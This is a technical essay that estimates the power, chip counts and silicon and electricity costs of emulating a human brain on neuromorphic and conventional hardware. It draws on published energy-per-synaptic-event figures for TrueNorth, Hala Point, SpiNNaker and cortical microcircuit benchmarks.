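# What neuromorphic energy per synaptic event implies for the hardware cost of whole brain emulation

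## From energy per synaptic event to the power of a whole brain

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings down to some chosen level of detail. Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, says people might want one if no other route to artificial intelligence is found, or if they want to copy an existing brain for its own properties or individuality. How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. The estimate below assumes a fairly coarse level, at which each model neuron adds up its inputs and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. A finer model could need far more computation. Sandberg cites an estimate of about 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which tracks ion currents, compared with 13 for a simpler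 model by Eugene Izhikevich.

Even coarse models run badly on ordinary computers, which fetch data from a separate memory and pass it between processors over general-purpose networks. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) explain that the brain's connections run long distances and carry sparse signals, so communication takes up most of the running time. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory beside its processing circuits and passes spikes between artificial neurons. Each chip in SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine, has 18 small processor cores with their own fast memory, and a router that copies one spike to many destinations, much as a branching nerve fibre does.

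A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, the junction between two neurons. A neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses therefore causes 5,000 events each time it fires. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (Höppner, Vogginger and colleagues, 2019) describes how a prototype of SpiNNaker's successor processes a spike. The receiving core looks up the sender's address, fetches a row of synapses from a larger memory outside the chip, and adds each synapse's weight (its strength) to a buffer for the target neuron. This is event-driven simulation, in which a synapse needs no computation until the next spike arrives. A time-driven simulation updates every synapse at every step, so with one-millisecond steps it makes a thousand updates per synapse per second even if no spikes arrive.

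### The formula and its inputs

If each event costs a known amount of energy, the power of the whole machine follows from one multiplication:

power = number of synapses × mean firing rate × energy per event

We use two reference brains, a low case with 10^14 synapses and a high case with 10^15. If each synapse receives one spike per second on average, that gives 10^14 or 10^15 synaptic events per second. A chip that spends 10 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per event would then draw 1 kilowatt in the low case and 10 kilowatts in the high case.

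The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, though it is the best known of the quantities. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons. With that many neurons, the two cases average roughly 1,200 and 11,600 synapses per neuron, close to the textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000. Individual neurons vary enormously. In the cerebellum, a granule cell receives about four excitatory inputs and a Purkinje cell about 26,000 active ones, according to *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012).

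Synapses are much harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a neocortical volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres, which gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex alone. The research group AI Impacts suggests 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. So the low case is probably somewhat too low, and the high case is generous.

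The power estimate also depends on whether we count individual synapses or connections between pairs of neurons. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts at least 30,000 synapses on one type of human cortical neuron, but notes that a connected pair of neurons usually shares several, about four on average in one part of the cortex. That leaves about 7,500 connections per neuron. Merging the synapses in each connection into a single weight would cut both synaptic events and storage by a factor of four, but would lose any differences between those synapses.

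Firing rate is the least certain input. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second (100 Hz), but recordings in living brains mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and those recordings may over-represent active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

Lennie started instead from the energy supply, measured as the cortex's consumption of ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. He assigned about half of it to the pumps that keep ions in balance, then subtracted what those pumps need to hold resting cells at their normal voltage. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute for the ion movements of spikes, which use 2.2 billion molecules per spike. This is enough for each of the 19 billion cortical neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second. Even with every doubtful assumption shifted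 towards less energy per spike, the rate rises only to 0.94 spikes per second.

Lennie's calculation relied on an outdated estimate, taken from the squid giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium. Howarth and colleagues used a factor of 1.24 instead, from measurements in mammalian cortical neurons. Putting that factor into Lennie's calculation raises the average firing rate from 0.16 Hz to about 0.22 Hz, which changes little. Howarth and colleagues' own energy budget assumes 4 Hz, but it is for rats, whose cortex uses three times as much glucose per gram as the human cortex and whose spikes each use less than a third as much energy as human spikes.

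One spike per second is thus near the top of what the energy supply in Lennie's estimate can support, and at the bottom of the 1 to 10 Hz range that Carlsmith's experts tended to use (Carlsmith himself settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz). The table shows how much the results depend on this rate. The last two columns give the brain's own 20 watts divided by the same event rates.

| Mean firing rate | Chip at 10 pJ, 10^14 synapses | Chip at 10 pJ, 10^15 synapses | Brain per event, 10^14 synapses | Brain per event, 10^15 synapses |
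|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 100 W | 1 kW | 2 pJ | 0.2 pJ |
| 1 Hz | 1 kW | 10 kW | 0.2 pJ | 0.02 pJ |
| 10 Hz | 10 kW | 100 kW | 0.02 pJ | 0.002 pJ |

If the brain has fewer synaptic events, the chip compares better for two reasons. The chip has fewer events to process, and the brain uses more energy on each one. In the top left corner, the chip and the brain differ by only a factor of five.

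### What the brain spends on an event

At one spike per second, the brain uses about 0.2 pJ per event in the low case and 0.02 pJ in the high case, so a chip that uses 10 pJ needs 50 or 500 times as much energy per event. Other published figures for the brain differ from these, partly because they are based on other synapse counts and firing rates, and partly because some include only a portion of the 20 watts. The physicist Karlheinz Meier, whose estimate Sandberg reports, split the power roughly equally between spikes and synaptic transmission: 100 billion neurons firing once a second at 10^-10 joules per spike, and 10^15 synapses each receiving one signal a second at 10^-14 joules per signal. His figure of 0.01 pJ per synaptic event therefore excludes the energy used to produce the spike.

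Lennie's numbers give both the average energy per synaptic event in the neocortex and the additional energy that one more event requires. The neocortex uses 44% of the brain's 20 watts, or 8.8 watts. With a firing rate of 0.16 Hz and 17,500 synapses per neuron, it handles about 5.3 × 10^13 events per second, so its total consumption averages about 0.17 pJ per event. Spikes and their synaptic effects account for only about an eighth of that consumption, so the additional energy for one more event is closer to 0.02 pJ.

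*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) provides separate evidence for similar values. It divides the primate cortex's energy use by its synapse density and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At Sandberg's rounded 10^-19 joules per molecule, that is 0.016 to 0.028 pJ per event if each synapse receives one spike per second, and 0.10 to 0.18 pJ at Lennie's lower rate.

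Estimates disagree about where the rest of the energy goes. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, built the rodent budget on which most later ones draw. They attributed 47% to spikes travelling along nerve fibres, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells, and 13% to resting voltages. The sodium correction lowered the spikes' share of signalling energy to 21% and put 59% at the synapses. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* puts 80% of the brain's energy at the synapses. Lennie's budget for the human cortex assigns 38% to resting voltages in neurons and their supporting cells, about 15% to spikes and everything they set off, and nearly half to work unrelated to signalling. Much of the difference comes from the assumed firing rate, since spikes and synapses use most of the energy in a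 budget that assumes 4 Hz.

Long-distance signalling is a large item in most of these budgets. In Lennie's, sending a spike along the axon, the neuron's outgoing fibre, takes a third of the spike's energy, and he left out the insulated stretches that run through the white matter. Housekeeping is another large item, with estimates of its share ranging from 25% in rodent cortex to 50% for the whole brain. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked housekeeping processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain. They attributed 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen use to rebuilding the two main parts of the cell's internal skeleton, and 18% to making lipids. Lennie's budget and Howarth and colleagues' have no separate entry for learning, although an emulation meant to go on living would need energy for it.

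The brain also uses almost as much energy at rest as during an effortful task, which adds about 5% according to an analysis that Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes. Because the 20 watts is nearly constant, dividing it by the rate of synaptic events gives an average that is a poor guide to how much energy an additional event would use.

### Total and incremental energy

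Chips have the same ambiguity, and engineers report both versions. Total energy per event is everything the machine draws divided by the events it processes. Incremental energy is the extra cost of one more event on a machine that is already running. For a machine with a steady background draw, the two are related in a simple way:

total energy per event = incremental energy + background power ÷ events per second

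Höppner and colleagues measured how much the total energy per synaptic event can exceed the energy added by one more event. On their four-core test chip at its lowest voltage, each additional event used 0.45 nanojoules. In a densely connected network with 16 million events per second, the chip drew 72.7 milliwatts, or 4.5 nanojoules per event. They then ran a sparse, irregularly firing network, which is closer to the behavior of much of the cortex, with 489,000 events per second. Power fell by only 7%, to 67.3 milliwatts, of which synapse processing used less than one milliwatt. The total per event therefore rose to 138 nanojoules, about 300 times the energy of each additional event.

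The problem is worse on a prototype than it would be on a full chip, because only four cores share the memory interface and router, which a full chip would share among many more. Even so, the energy used by the cores alone rose from 1.5 to 39 nanojoules per event between the same two networks.

When Höppner and colleagues compared their chip with others, they had to list total and incremental energy per synaptic event in separate columns, and most systems had an entry in only one. IBM's TrueNorth is listed at 26 pJ total and Intel's Loihi at 23.6 pJ incremental, so the two figures are close but measure different things. The analog chip ROLLS is listed at 0.077 pJ incremental. With that figure, the formula gives 7.7 watts for a whole brain in the low case, which isn't comparable to the real brain's 20 watts because the brain's 0.2 pJ per event is a total. The brain's incremental energy per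 event, going by Lennie's figures for the cortex, is several times lower than that of ROLLS, and the table gives no total for ROLLS.

Multiplying an incremental rating by the brain's event rate gives only the part of the power that varies with activity. A total rating includes the background power, but it applies to a whole brain only if the larger machine stays as busy as the benchmark did. Chip designers have every reason to quote their best case, which is usually a busy one. Brains are much less active, so a total rating will probably understate the power an emulation needs.

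### Synapses that stay silent

At Lennie's firing rate, spikes reach a synapse six seconds apart on average, and the machine has to store the synapse's weight and target the whole time. The format that Höppner and colleagues use takes 32 bits per synapse, so the synapses alone need 400 terabytes in the low case and 4,000 in the high case. Carlsmith recounts that Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in his own large simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

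More often, researchers buy more hardware. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) modelled 1.5 billion neurons on graphics processors (GPUs). When the number of synapses per neuron rose from 100 to 1,000, the number of GPUs also rose from 100 to 1,000, because the extra synapses had to be stored. At that density of 1.5 billion synapses per GPU, the low case would take about 67,000 GPUs and the high case about 670,000.

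The number of neuromorphic chips needed is likewise the number of synapses divided by the most that each chip can hold, active or not. ROLLS uses little energy per event but holds only about 128,000 synapses, so the low case would need nearly 800 million chips. Each chip draws some background power and costs money to make. If the brain's actual firing rate were a tenth of the assumed rate, the energy spent on events would fall tenfold, but the number of chips needed to store the synapses would not change.

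## TrueNorth and Hala Point scaled up to a human brain

Published figures for two neuromorphic systems, TrueNorth and Hala Point, show how far apart the energy estimate and the storage estimate can be. IBM announced TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons, in 2014. Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. We can scale each system up to a brain by energy per synaptic event, by the number of neurons it simulates, or by its synapse capacity, the largest number of synapses it can store. We calculated the brain-scale results below from published specifications, except where we name someone else's estimate.

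### TrueNorth

*One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, by project leader Modha (2014), lists TrueNorth's power as 70 milliwatts and its efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. That is about 22 pJ per event, so the low case needs 2.2 kilowatts and the high case needs 22 kilowatts. Höppner and colleagues' comparison of chips gives 26 pJ, which would raise these to 2.6 and 26 kilowatts, a small difference compared with those that follow.

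Each TrueNorth chip stores 256 million synapses, so holding the 10^14 synapses of the low case takes about 390,000 chips, which draw 27 kilowatts. Matching only the brain's neuron count would take 86,000 chips and 6 kilowatts.

Chips also need boards, power supplies and links. Modha planned a rack of 4,096 chips, with 4 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses, that would use about 4 kilowatts. The chips would use less than 300 watts of that, or about 7%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Brain-Inspired Power*. *Brain-Inspired Power* also scaled the rack up to 100 trillion synapses and estimated 400 kilowatts, "most likely more".

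IBM was aiming for much lower power. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* reported that its long-term goal was a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that ran on a single kilowatt. At that scale, the planned racks would have drawn 400 times as much power, and the chips alone 27 times as much. The racks would still have used far less power than ordinary supercomputers. IBM had already simulated 100 trillion synapses on 96 racks of the Sequoia supercomputer, 1,500 times slower than real time, and Modha estimated that a real-time version would need 12 gigawatts.

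The 2.2 and 27 kilowatt estimates differ because IBM rated the chip at a higher level of activity than the reference brains have. At the rated efficiency, 70 milliwatts supports 3.2 billion operations per second, or 12.6 per synapse, while the reference brains have only one per synapse per second. With enough chips to store every synapse, each chip would do about a thirteenth of its rated work, but its power would probably hardly fall. neural-loop's *TrueNorth*, an entry in a community database of neuromorphic hardware, lists a peak of 58 billion operations per second and an efficiency of 400 billion operations per second per watt. If both figures describe the same operating conditions, the chip does 18 times the rated work for about twice the power, which implies that an idle chip would draw about 66 milliwatts.

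Even 390,000 chips is a minimum because of how TrueNorth stores synapses. Each of its 4,096 cores has 256 input lines crossing 256 neurons, with one possible synapse at each crossing, so a neuron can have at most 256 inputs. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit unrealistic. A programmer would have to split a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs across many model neurons, and every crossing that the brain's wiring leaves empty would waste storage.

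### Hala Point

Intel rates Hala Point at 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses, 380 trillion synaptic operations per second and a maximum of 2,600 watts. If the machine reaches its top speed at its maximum power, each synaptic event uses about 6.8 pJ. Emulating a brain at that energy per event would take 0.7 kilowatts in the low case and 7 kilowatts in the high case, a third of the power implied by TrueNorth's rating.

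Intel also advertises more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt, but this figure appears to include operations that the machine skipped. Intel's small print describes a test network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active. If only one in a hundred operations took place, each used 6.7 pJ, almost the same as before. Without this correction, the formula would give 7 watts for the low-case brain, which is less than the brain itself uses.

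Matching the brain's neuron count would take 75 Hala Points, which would draw about 0.2 megawatts at full power. Matching its synapse count would take about 780 Hala Points in the low case, containing 900,000 chips and drawing 2 megawatts, and ten times as many in the high case.

| Route | TrueNorth, 10^14 synapses | TrueNorth, 10^15 synapses | Hala Point, 10^14 synapses | Hala Point, 10^15 synapses |
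|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per event | 2.2 kW | 22 kW | 0.7 kW | 7 kW |
| Neuron count | 86,000 chips, 86 kW | 86,000 chips, 86 kW | 86,000 chips, 0.2 MW | 86,000 chips, 0.2 MW |
| Synapse capacity | 390,000 chips, 0.4 MW | 3.9 million chips, 4 MW | 900,000 chips, 2 MW | 9 million chips, 20 MW |

In the lower two rows, the TrueNorth figures use the power of IBM's planned rack and the Hala Point figures use Intel's maximum.

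For Hala Point, the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 3,000 because at top speed the machine processes about 3,000 events per second for every synapse it stores. This design suits networks that recognize speech or steer a car, which reuse a small set of weights as fast as they can. Intel states that Hala Point is not intended for neuroscience modeling. A brain emulated in real time needs a very large set of synapses, each used far less often, so nearly all of the machine's speed would go unused.

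The second and third rows differ for a simpler reason. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, while the low-case brain has nearly 1,200. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”* calculated that a brain's worth of Loihi 2 chips would use 226.2 kilowatts, about 11,000 times the power of a real brain. This estimate is wrong because it divided 100 billion neurons by the number in Hala Point and left out synapses. The resulting 87 machines could store about 11 trillion synapses, a ninth of the low case and about a ninetieth of the high one.

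### Power at low activity

The 2-megawatt figure is calculated with every machine at maximum power, even though each would be doing only about 1/3,000 of the work it could do. Each machine's actual draw would be closer to its idle power, which we can estimate from measurements several groups have made on Loihi 2.

*Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a network that predicts a car's steering angle from video. When frames arrived slowly, at about 138 per second, the chip used 1.26 millijoules per frame, of which computation took only 0.07. The other 1.19 millijoules per frame amount to 0.16 watts of background power. A similar calculation from the keyword-recognition tests in *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (Meszaros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives about 0.1 watts.

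Both groups used single-chip boards, and large systems seem to do worse. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, spread a language model over 24 chips so that only one chip was working at any moment. From a single-chip test, they had expected a total of about 4 watts. The system used 405 millijoules per token (a short piece of text) at 41.5 tokens per second, which is nearly 17 watts, or 0.7 watts per chip. They attribute part of the slowdown they saw to communication between chips, and expect further optimization to reduce the energy used.

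At 0.1 watts each, 900,000 chips would draw 90 kilowatts, and at 0.7 watts each, about 630 kilowatts. We lean towards the higher figure because a brain-sized machine would be a multi-chip system. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) puts Hala Point at about 1.15 kilowatts by multiplying the worst-case draw of a single chip by the number of chips, which would bring the low case to 0.9 megawatts. So 2 megawatts is probably too high by a factor of two or more, if the chips can hold as many synapses as Intel says.

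### How many synapses fit in practice

There is reason to doubt that Loihi 2 chips can hold as many synapses as Intel advertises. Intel's total for Hala Point works out at 111 million synapses per chip. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 megabytes of on-chip memory for Loihi 2, which leaves 2.2 bits per synapse for the weight, target and everything else. Loihi 2 normally uses 8-bit weights. If those weights filled all the memory, a chip would hold 31 million of them, and the low case would need 3.2 million chips. The advertised capacity seems to require either very coarse weights or many synapses that share one stored value.

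Wang and colleagues at Sandia fitted the connectome of an adult fruit fly, a complete map of its brain's wiring with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto Loihi 2. By Intel's figures, half a chip would have been enough for the synapses. They needed 12 chips, even after merging all the synapses between each pair of neurons, which cut the synapse count to 15 million.

The fly's connectome was hard to fit on the chips because some neurons have far more connections than others. Most have a modest number, but one receives input from 10,356 others, and each core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. The team tried two ways of compressing the wiring. In the first, a neuron sends one message to a core, which passes it on to all the targets there. This took 20 chips, and the team still had to cap the inputs of the best-connected neurons at 4,096. In the second, inputs to a neuron that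 have the same weight share a single entry in memory. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron to 165, and the whole connectome fitted on 12 chips, with an average of 56% of core memory in use. The limit was then the size of the programs that send spikes out of each core.

That second method works only if the weights never change. If two synapses share an entry, changing one's weight also changes the other's, so an emulation meant to form memories would need something closer to the 20-chip version.

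At the fly's density of about 4 million synapses per chip, the low-case brain would need 24 million chips, or nearly 21,000 Hala Points. They would draw 54 megawatts at maximum power, or 17 megawatts at 0.7 watts per chip. We wouldn't treat this as a forecast, because Wang and colleagues assigned neurons to cores with a fairly simple method, and better software should pack them more tightly. But a human brain has more connections per neuron than a fly's, and much longer ones, which may make routing harder. For the 900,000 chips in the table, we assumed that none of these problems arise.

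### Newer machines

Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China unveiled in August 2025, has more neurons than Hala Point but supports about as many synapses per watt. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it has 960 chips, over 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses and a typical power of about 2,000 watts. This works out to 50 million synapses per watt, compared with 49 million for Hala Point at maximum power. A low-case brain would need 1,000 of these machines and the same 2 megawatts. Researchers were still publishing work on Loihi 2 in 2026, including *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which simulates the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

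SpiNNaker2 might do better, because each chip can use cheap external memory. The largest installation, at the Technical University of Dresden, went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 chips, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*, and its builders expect it to simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. Sandia has a smaller one with 1,152 chips, the same number as Hala Point. Tom's Hardware's *'Brain-inspired' supercomputer with no GPUs or storage switched on* reports that each of Sandia's 48-chip boards carries 96 gigabytes of memory, or 2 gigabytes per chip. At 32 bits per synapse, that holds 500 million synapses, more than four times Loihi 2's advertised capacity, without compressing the weights.

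SpiNNaker2 is also fast enough. A chip with 500 million synapses receives 500 million events per second in our reference brains. Scholze and colleagues report that the chip can process over 1.8 billion, and that its memory links can deliver about 1.6 billion synapses per second if nothing else uses them. In the low case, the number of neurons now determines how many chips are needed. At 150,000 neurons per chip, a brain needs about 570,000 chips, which have more than enough memory for 10^14 synapses. The high case needs 2 million chips to store its synapses.

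Scholze and colleagues measured 0.24 watts for a SpiNNaker2 chip with its cores asleep at low voltage and 1.25 watts with all of them busy at high voltage. The low-case machine would therefore draw between 0.14 and 0.7 megawatts, and the high-case machine between 0.5 and 2.5, before adding the external memory, boards and cooling. Both ranges are below Hala Point's 2 and 20 megawatts, especially in the high case. Yet a fully busy SpiNNaker2 chip spends about 700 pJ on each event, a hundred times as much as Hala Point, so ranking the two machines by energy per event would give the wrong order for storing a brain.

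This design is still theoretical. The software for spiking networks on SpiNNaker2 cannot yet use external memory, so weights must fit in the chip's 19.8 megabytes of memory, which holds at most 5 million synapses. With that limit, the low case would need 20 million chips. Scholze and colleagues say the restriction will disappear once the software supports external memory. Software for running large networks across the Dresden machine is also still in development.

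### Silicon and electricity

Hala Point is a research prototype that Intel does not sell, so it has no list price, but we can work out how much silicon a brain-sized version would need. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (Brehove, Tumpa and colleagues, 2025) gives the area of a Loihi 2 chip, the kind Hala Point uses, as 31 square millimetres. Scholze and colleagues list 60 for both generations of Loihi, but The Next Platform describes the second as about half the size of the first, so 31 is probably right.

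The 900,000 chips in the low case then have a total area of 28 square metres. About 400 standard silicon wafers, each 300 millimetres across, would supply this area if none were lost to edges or defects. The high case would take about 4,000 wafers. Building the low case with TrueNorth, an older and much larger chip at 4.3 square centimetres, would take about 2,400.

We did not find a reliable price for a wafer from Intel's process, so we use $10,000 as a placeholder that is easy to scale. The silicon would then cost $4 million in the low case and $40 million in the high case. At the density that Wang and colleagues achieved with the fly, the low case would rise to about $105 million.

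These estimates cover only the silicon. A complete machine would also need packaging and testing, boards, links between chips, power supplies, cooling and assembly. IBM's planned rack suggests these additions can be large, since 93% of its power would have gone to something other than the chips. The estimates also exclude design, another large cost. By 2014 the US defense research agency DARPA had spent about $53 million on the IBM project that produced TrueNorth, according to Scientific American, more than ten times our placeholder cost for the low-case silicon.

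Electricity is easier to estimate. In the low case, a 2-megawatt machine running all year uses about 18 gigawatt-hours. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a round number chosen for easy scaling, that costs $1.8 million a year, compared with $18 million in the high case. If idle chips draw 0.7 watts each, the low-case bill falls to about $550,000 a year. At the 0.7 kilowatts estimated from energy per event, it would be about $600 a year.

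## One cortical circuit measured on neuromorphic and ordinary hardware

Designers choose the network they use to rate a chip, and that choice can greatly change the result. van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, cite two earlier measurements of SpiNNaker's total energy per synaptic event, 20 and 110 nanojoules. Both came from networks with fewer synapses and a coarser time step than a realistic model of cortex needs. When they ran such a model on the same kind of chip, it used 5,900 nanojoules per event. Several other groups have since run that model on their own hardware, so their results can be compared much more fairly than chip ratings can.

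### The benchmark circuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's cortical microcircuit models the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface. It has 77,169 simple spiking neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron. The neurons fire 3.2 times per second on average. According to van Albada and colleagues, this is the smallest network that can have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance of connection between any two neurons. About half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from outside the circuit, and the benchmark replaces the input from those synapses with a steady current or random spikes.

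*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to run the test. A simulation must first reproduce the firing rates, irregularity and correlations of a reference run, because a less accurate simulation needs less work. The energy per event is the total energy measured at the wall socket while the simulation runs, divided by the number of events, which is about 9.6 billion for ten seconds of model time. The total excludes the energy used to build the network beforehand.

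Senk and colleagues note that these rules let a program pass the accuracy test even if it replaces individual synaptic weights with one average per population, or generates connections from random numbers whenever it needs them. Both shortcuts save a lot of memory, but neither would work for an emulation of a particular brain.

### From microjoules to megawatts

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) compares the best published results for each type of hardware and adds its own for the IPU, a processor that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Two of the other entries use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. The table gives the energy per synaptic event in microjoules (µJ, each a million picojoules) and the power we get by multiplying it by the event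 rates of the two reference brains.

| Hardware | Energy per event | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1 | 0.601 µJ | 60 MW | 600 MW | Whole system at the wall socket |
| Two servers with four AMD processors | 0.48 µJ | 48 MW | 480 MW | Servers |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 0.074 µJ | 7.4 MW | 74 MW | Whole workstation |
| neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs | 0.048 µJ | 4.8 MW | 48 MW | Boards with external memory |
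| One Agilex 7 FPGA | 0.021 or 0.009 µJ | 2.1 or 0.9 MW | 21 or 9 MW | Whole board, or the FPGA alone |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.013 µJ | 1.3 MW | 13 MW | IPUs alone |

The servers use somewhat less energy if the simulation can run more slowly. Senk and colleagues list a single server with two processors at 0.33 µJ per synaptic event, which would bring the low case to 33 megawatts. Even the smallest power figure in the table is 45,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

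The real requirement is probably higher because, as with Hala Point, the faster machines cannot store enough synapses to use their spare speed. The IPUs run the microcircuit 22.7 times faster than real time, but storing it takes at least four of them. The low case has about 333,000 times as many synapses, so it needs 1.3 million IPUs.

Schöfmann and colleagues' energy and speed figures imply that four IPUs draw about 290 watts while working. A low-case machine would therefore draw 96 megawatts at full speed, and the emulated brain would run about 23 times faster than a real one. Slowing it to real time would save power, but the amount depends on how much the chips draw while idle. The chips could not be switched off between steps, because their memory loses its contents without power.

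SpiNNaker 1 runs the circuit in real time with no speed to spare, but multiplying its energy per synaptic event by a brain's event rate still underestimates the power it would need. A synapse in the microcircuit receives 3.2 spikes per second, compared with one per second in our reference brains, and most of SpiNNaker's power does not depend on activity. Rhodes and colleagues measured about 410 watts with the machine booted but idle and 550 watts with the circuit running. The low case would need 333,000 machines, which would draw 137 megawatts when idle and 183 megawatts at the benchmark's firing rate.

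### Why the circuit needs nanojoules when chips promise picojoules

The ratings of TrueNorth and Hala Point work out to roughly 22 and 7 pJ per event. The microcircuit results are hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher. Idle power is the easiest part of this gap to measure. On SpiNNaker 1, the simulation accounted for only about 25% of the energy, and keeping the machine running took the rest. Some of that was avoidable, because the software allocated 576 chips and kept them all on, although the circuit used only 318. Even if we count only the extra power that the simulation drew, each event took 0.15 µJ, more than 20,000 times Hala Point's rating.

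Finding synapses in memory uses much of the remaining energy. For each spike, an ordinary processor has to fetch about 3,900 synapses from scattered addresses, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. The IPU avoids most of this wait because each of its 1,472 cores has its own fast memory. Delivering spikes is still the slowest part of the simulation, and updating the neurons is the fastest.

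The work is also hard to divide evenly. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the IPUs' 35,328 parallel threads handle an average of 2.7 synaptic events each per time step, while the busiest handles about 18. Every core must wait for the slowest before the next step can begin. A rating measured on a regular network, with all the circuits busy, includes little of this waiting.

Moving spikes between processors adds further overhead. On SpiNNaker 1, some cores received spikes that had no targets there, and could detect this only after fetching data for them. For sparsely connected populations, such spikes made up about half of the traffic. Cores that fell behind discarded spikes to keep up with real time, and the run in the table lost about 3% of its synaptic events, although the network's overall activity still matched the reference.

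The microcircuit's synaptic currents fade within about half a millisecond, so simulating it requires time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, ten times finer than SpiNNaker's designers had planned for. Synapses are updated only when a spike arrives, but every neuron is updated at every step, or 10,000 times per second. This makes about 770 million neuron updates per second, compared with 960 million synaptic events. With such short steps and so many synapses per neuron, Rhodes and colleagues could fit only 256 neurons on a SpiNNaker chip, for which Scholze and colleagues list a capacity of 16,000.

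### How comparable the measurements are

The table exaggerates some differences between machines because its measurements cover different equipment. SpiNNaker's figure includes fans, power supplies and a network switch, while the IPU figure leaves out the host computer and everything else around the chips. The IPU figure is 3.6 times lower than neuroAIx's, but Schöfmann and colleagues point out that neuroAIx's figure includes external memory and other parts of the board.

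The single FPGA shows how much this can matter. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, Lindqvist and Podobas (2024) measured 44.9 watts for the whole board, including parts they did not use, and 16.3 watts for the FPGA itself. Their published energies of 21 and 9 nanojoules per synaptic event are hard to reconcile with these readings. The simulation took 8.13 seconds to cover ten seconds of model time, so with 9.6 billion events we get 38 and 14 nanojoules. They may have counted events differently. Our figures would raise the low case to 3.8 or 1.4 megawatts, and would make the FPGA slightly less efficient than the IPUs on the narrower measurement.

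The hardware's age is a bigger problem for judging neuromorphic design. SpiNNaker 1 uses a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, while the RTX 4090 uses a 5-nanometre one, and smaller transistors generally need less energy. Senk and colleagues argue that dedicated designs are faster than ordinary processors once one allows for this difference. The neuroAIx results support their argument, because its FPGAs use a 28-nanometre process, yet it is both faster and more efficient than the RTX 4090.

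### Does neuromorphic hardware lead?

In van Albada and colleagues' 2018 comparison, the neuromorphic system SpiNNaker used 5.9 µJ per synaptic event, and NEST, a simulation program for ordinary computers, used 5.8 µJ on a computing cluster. SpiNNaker also ran 20 times slower than real time. (Later tables list SpiNNaker at 4.4 µJ, but in the original paper that is the figure for NEST without the cluster's network switch.) A year later, Rhodes and colleagues ran the circuit on SpiNNaker in real time and cut the energy per event about tenfold by dividing the work differently among the cores. SpiNNaker then used much less energy per event than the published results for conventional clusters, and about as much as graphics cards.

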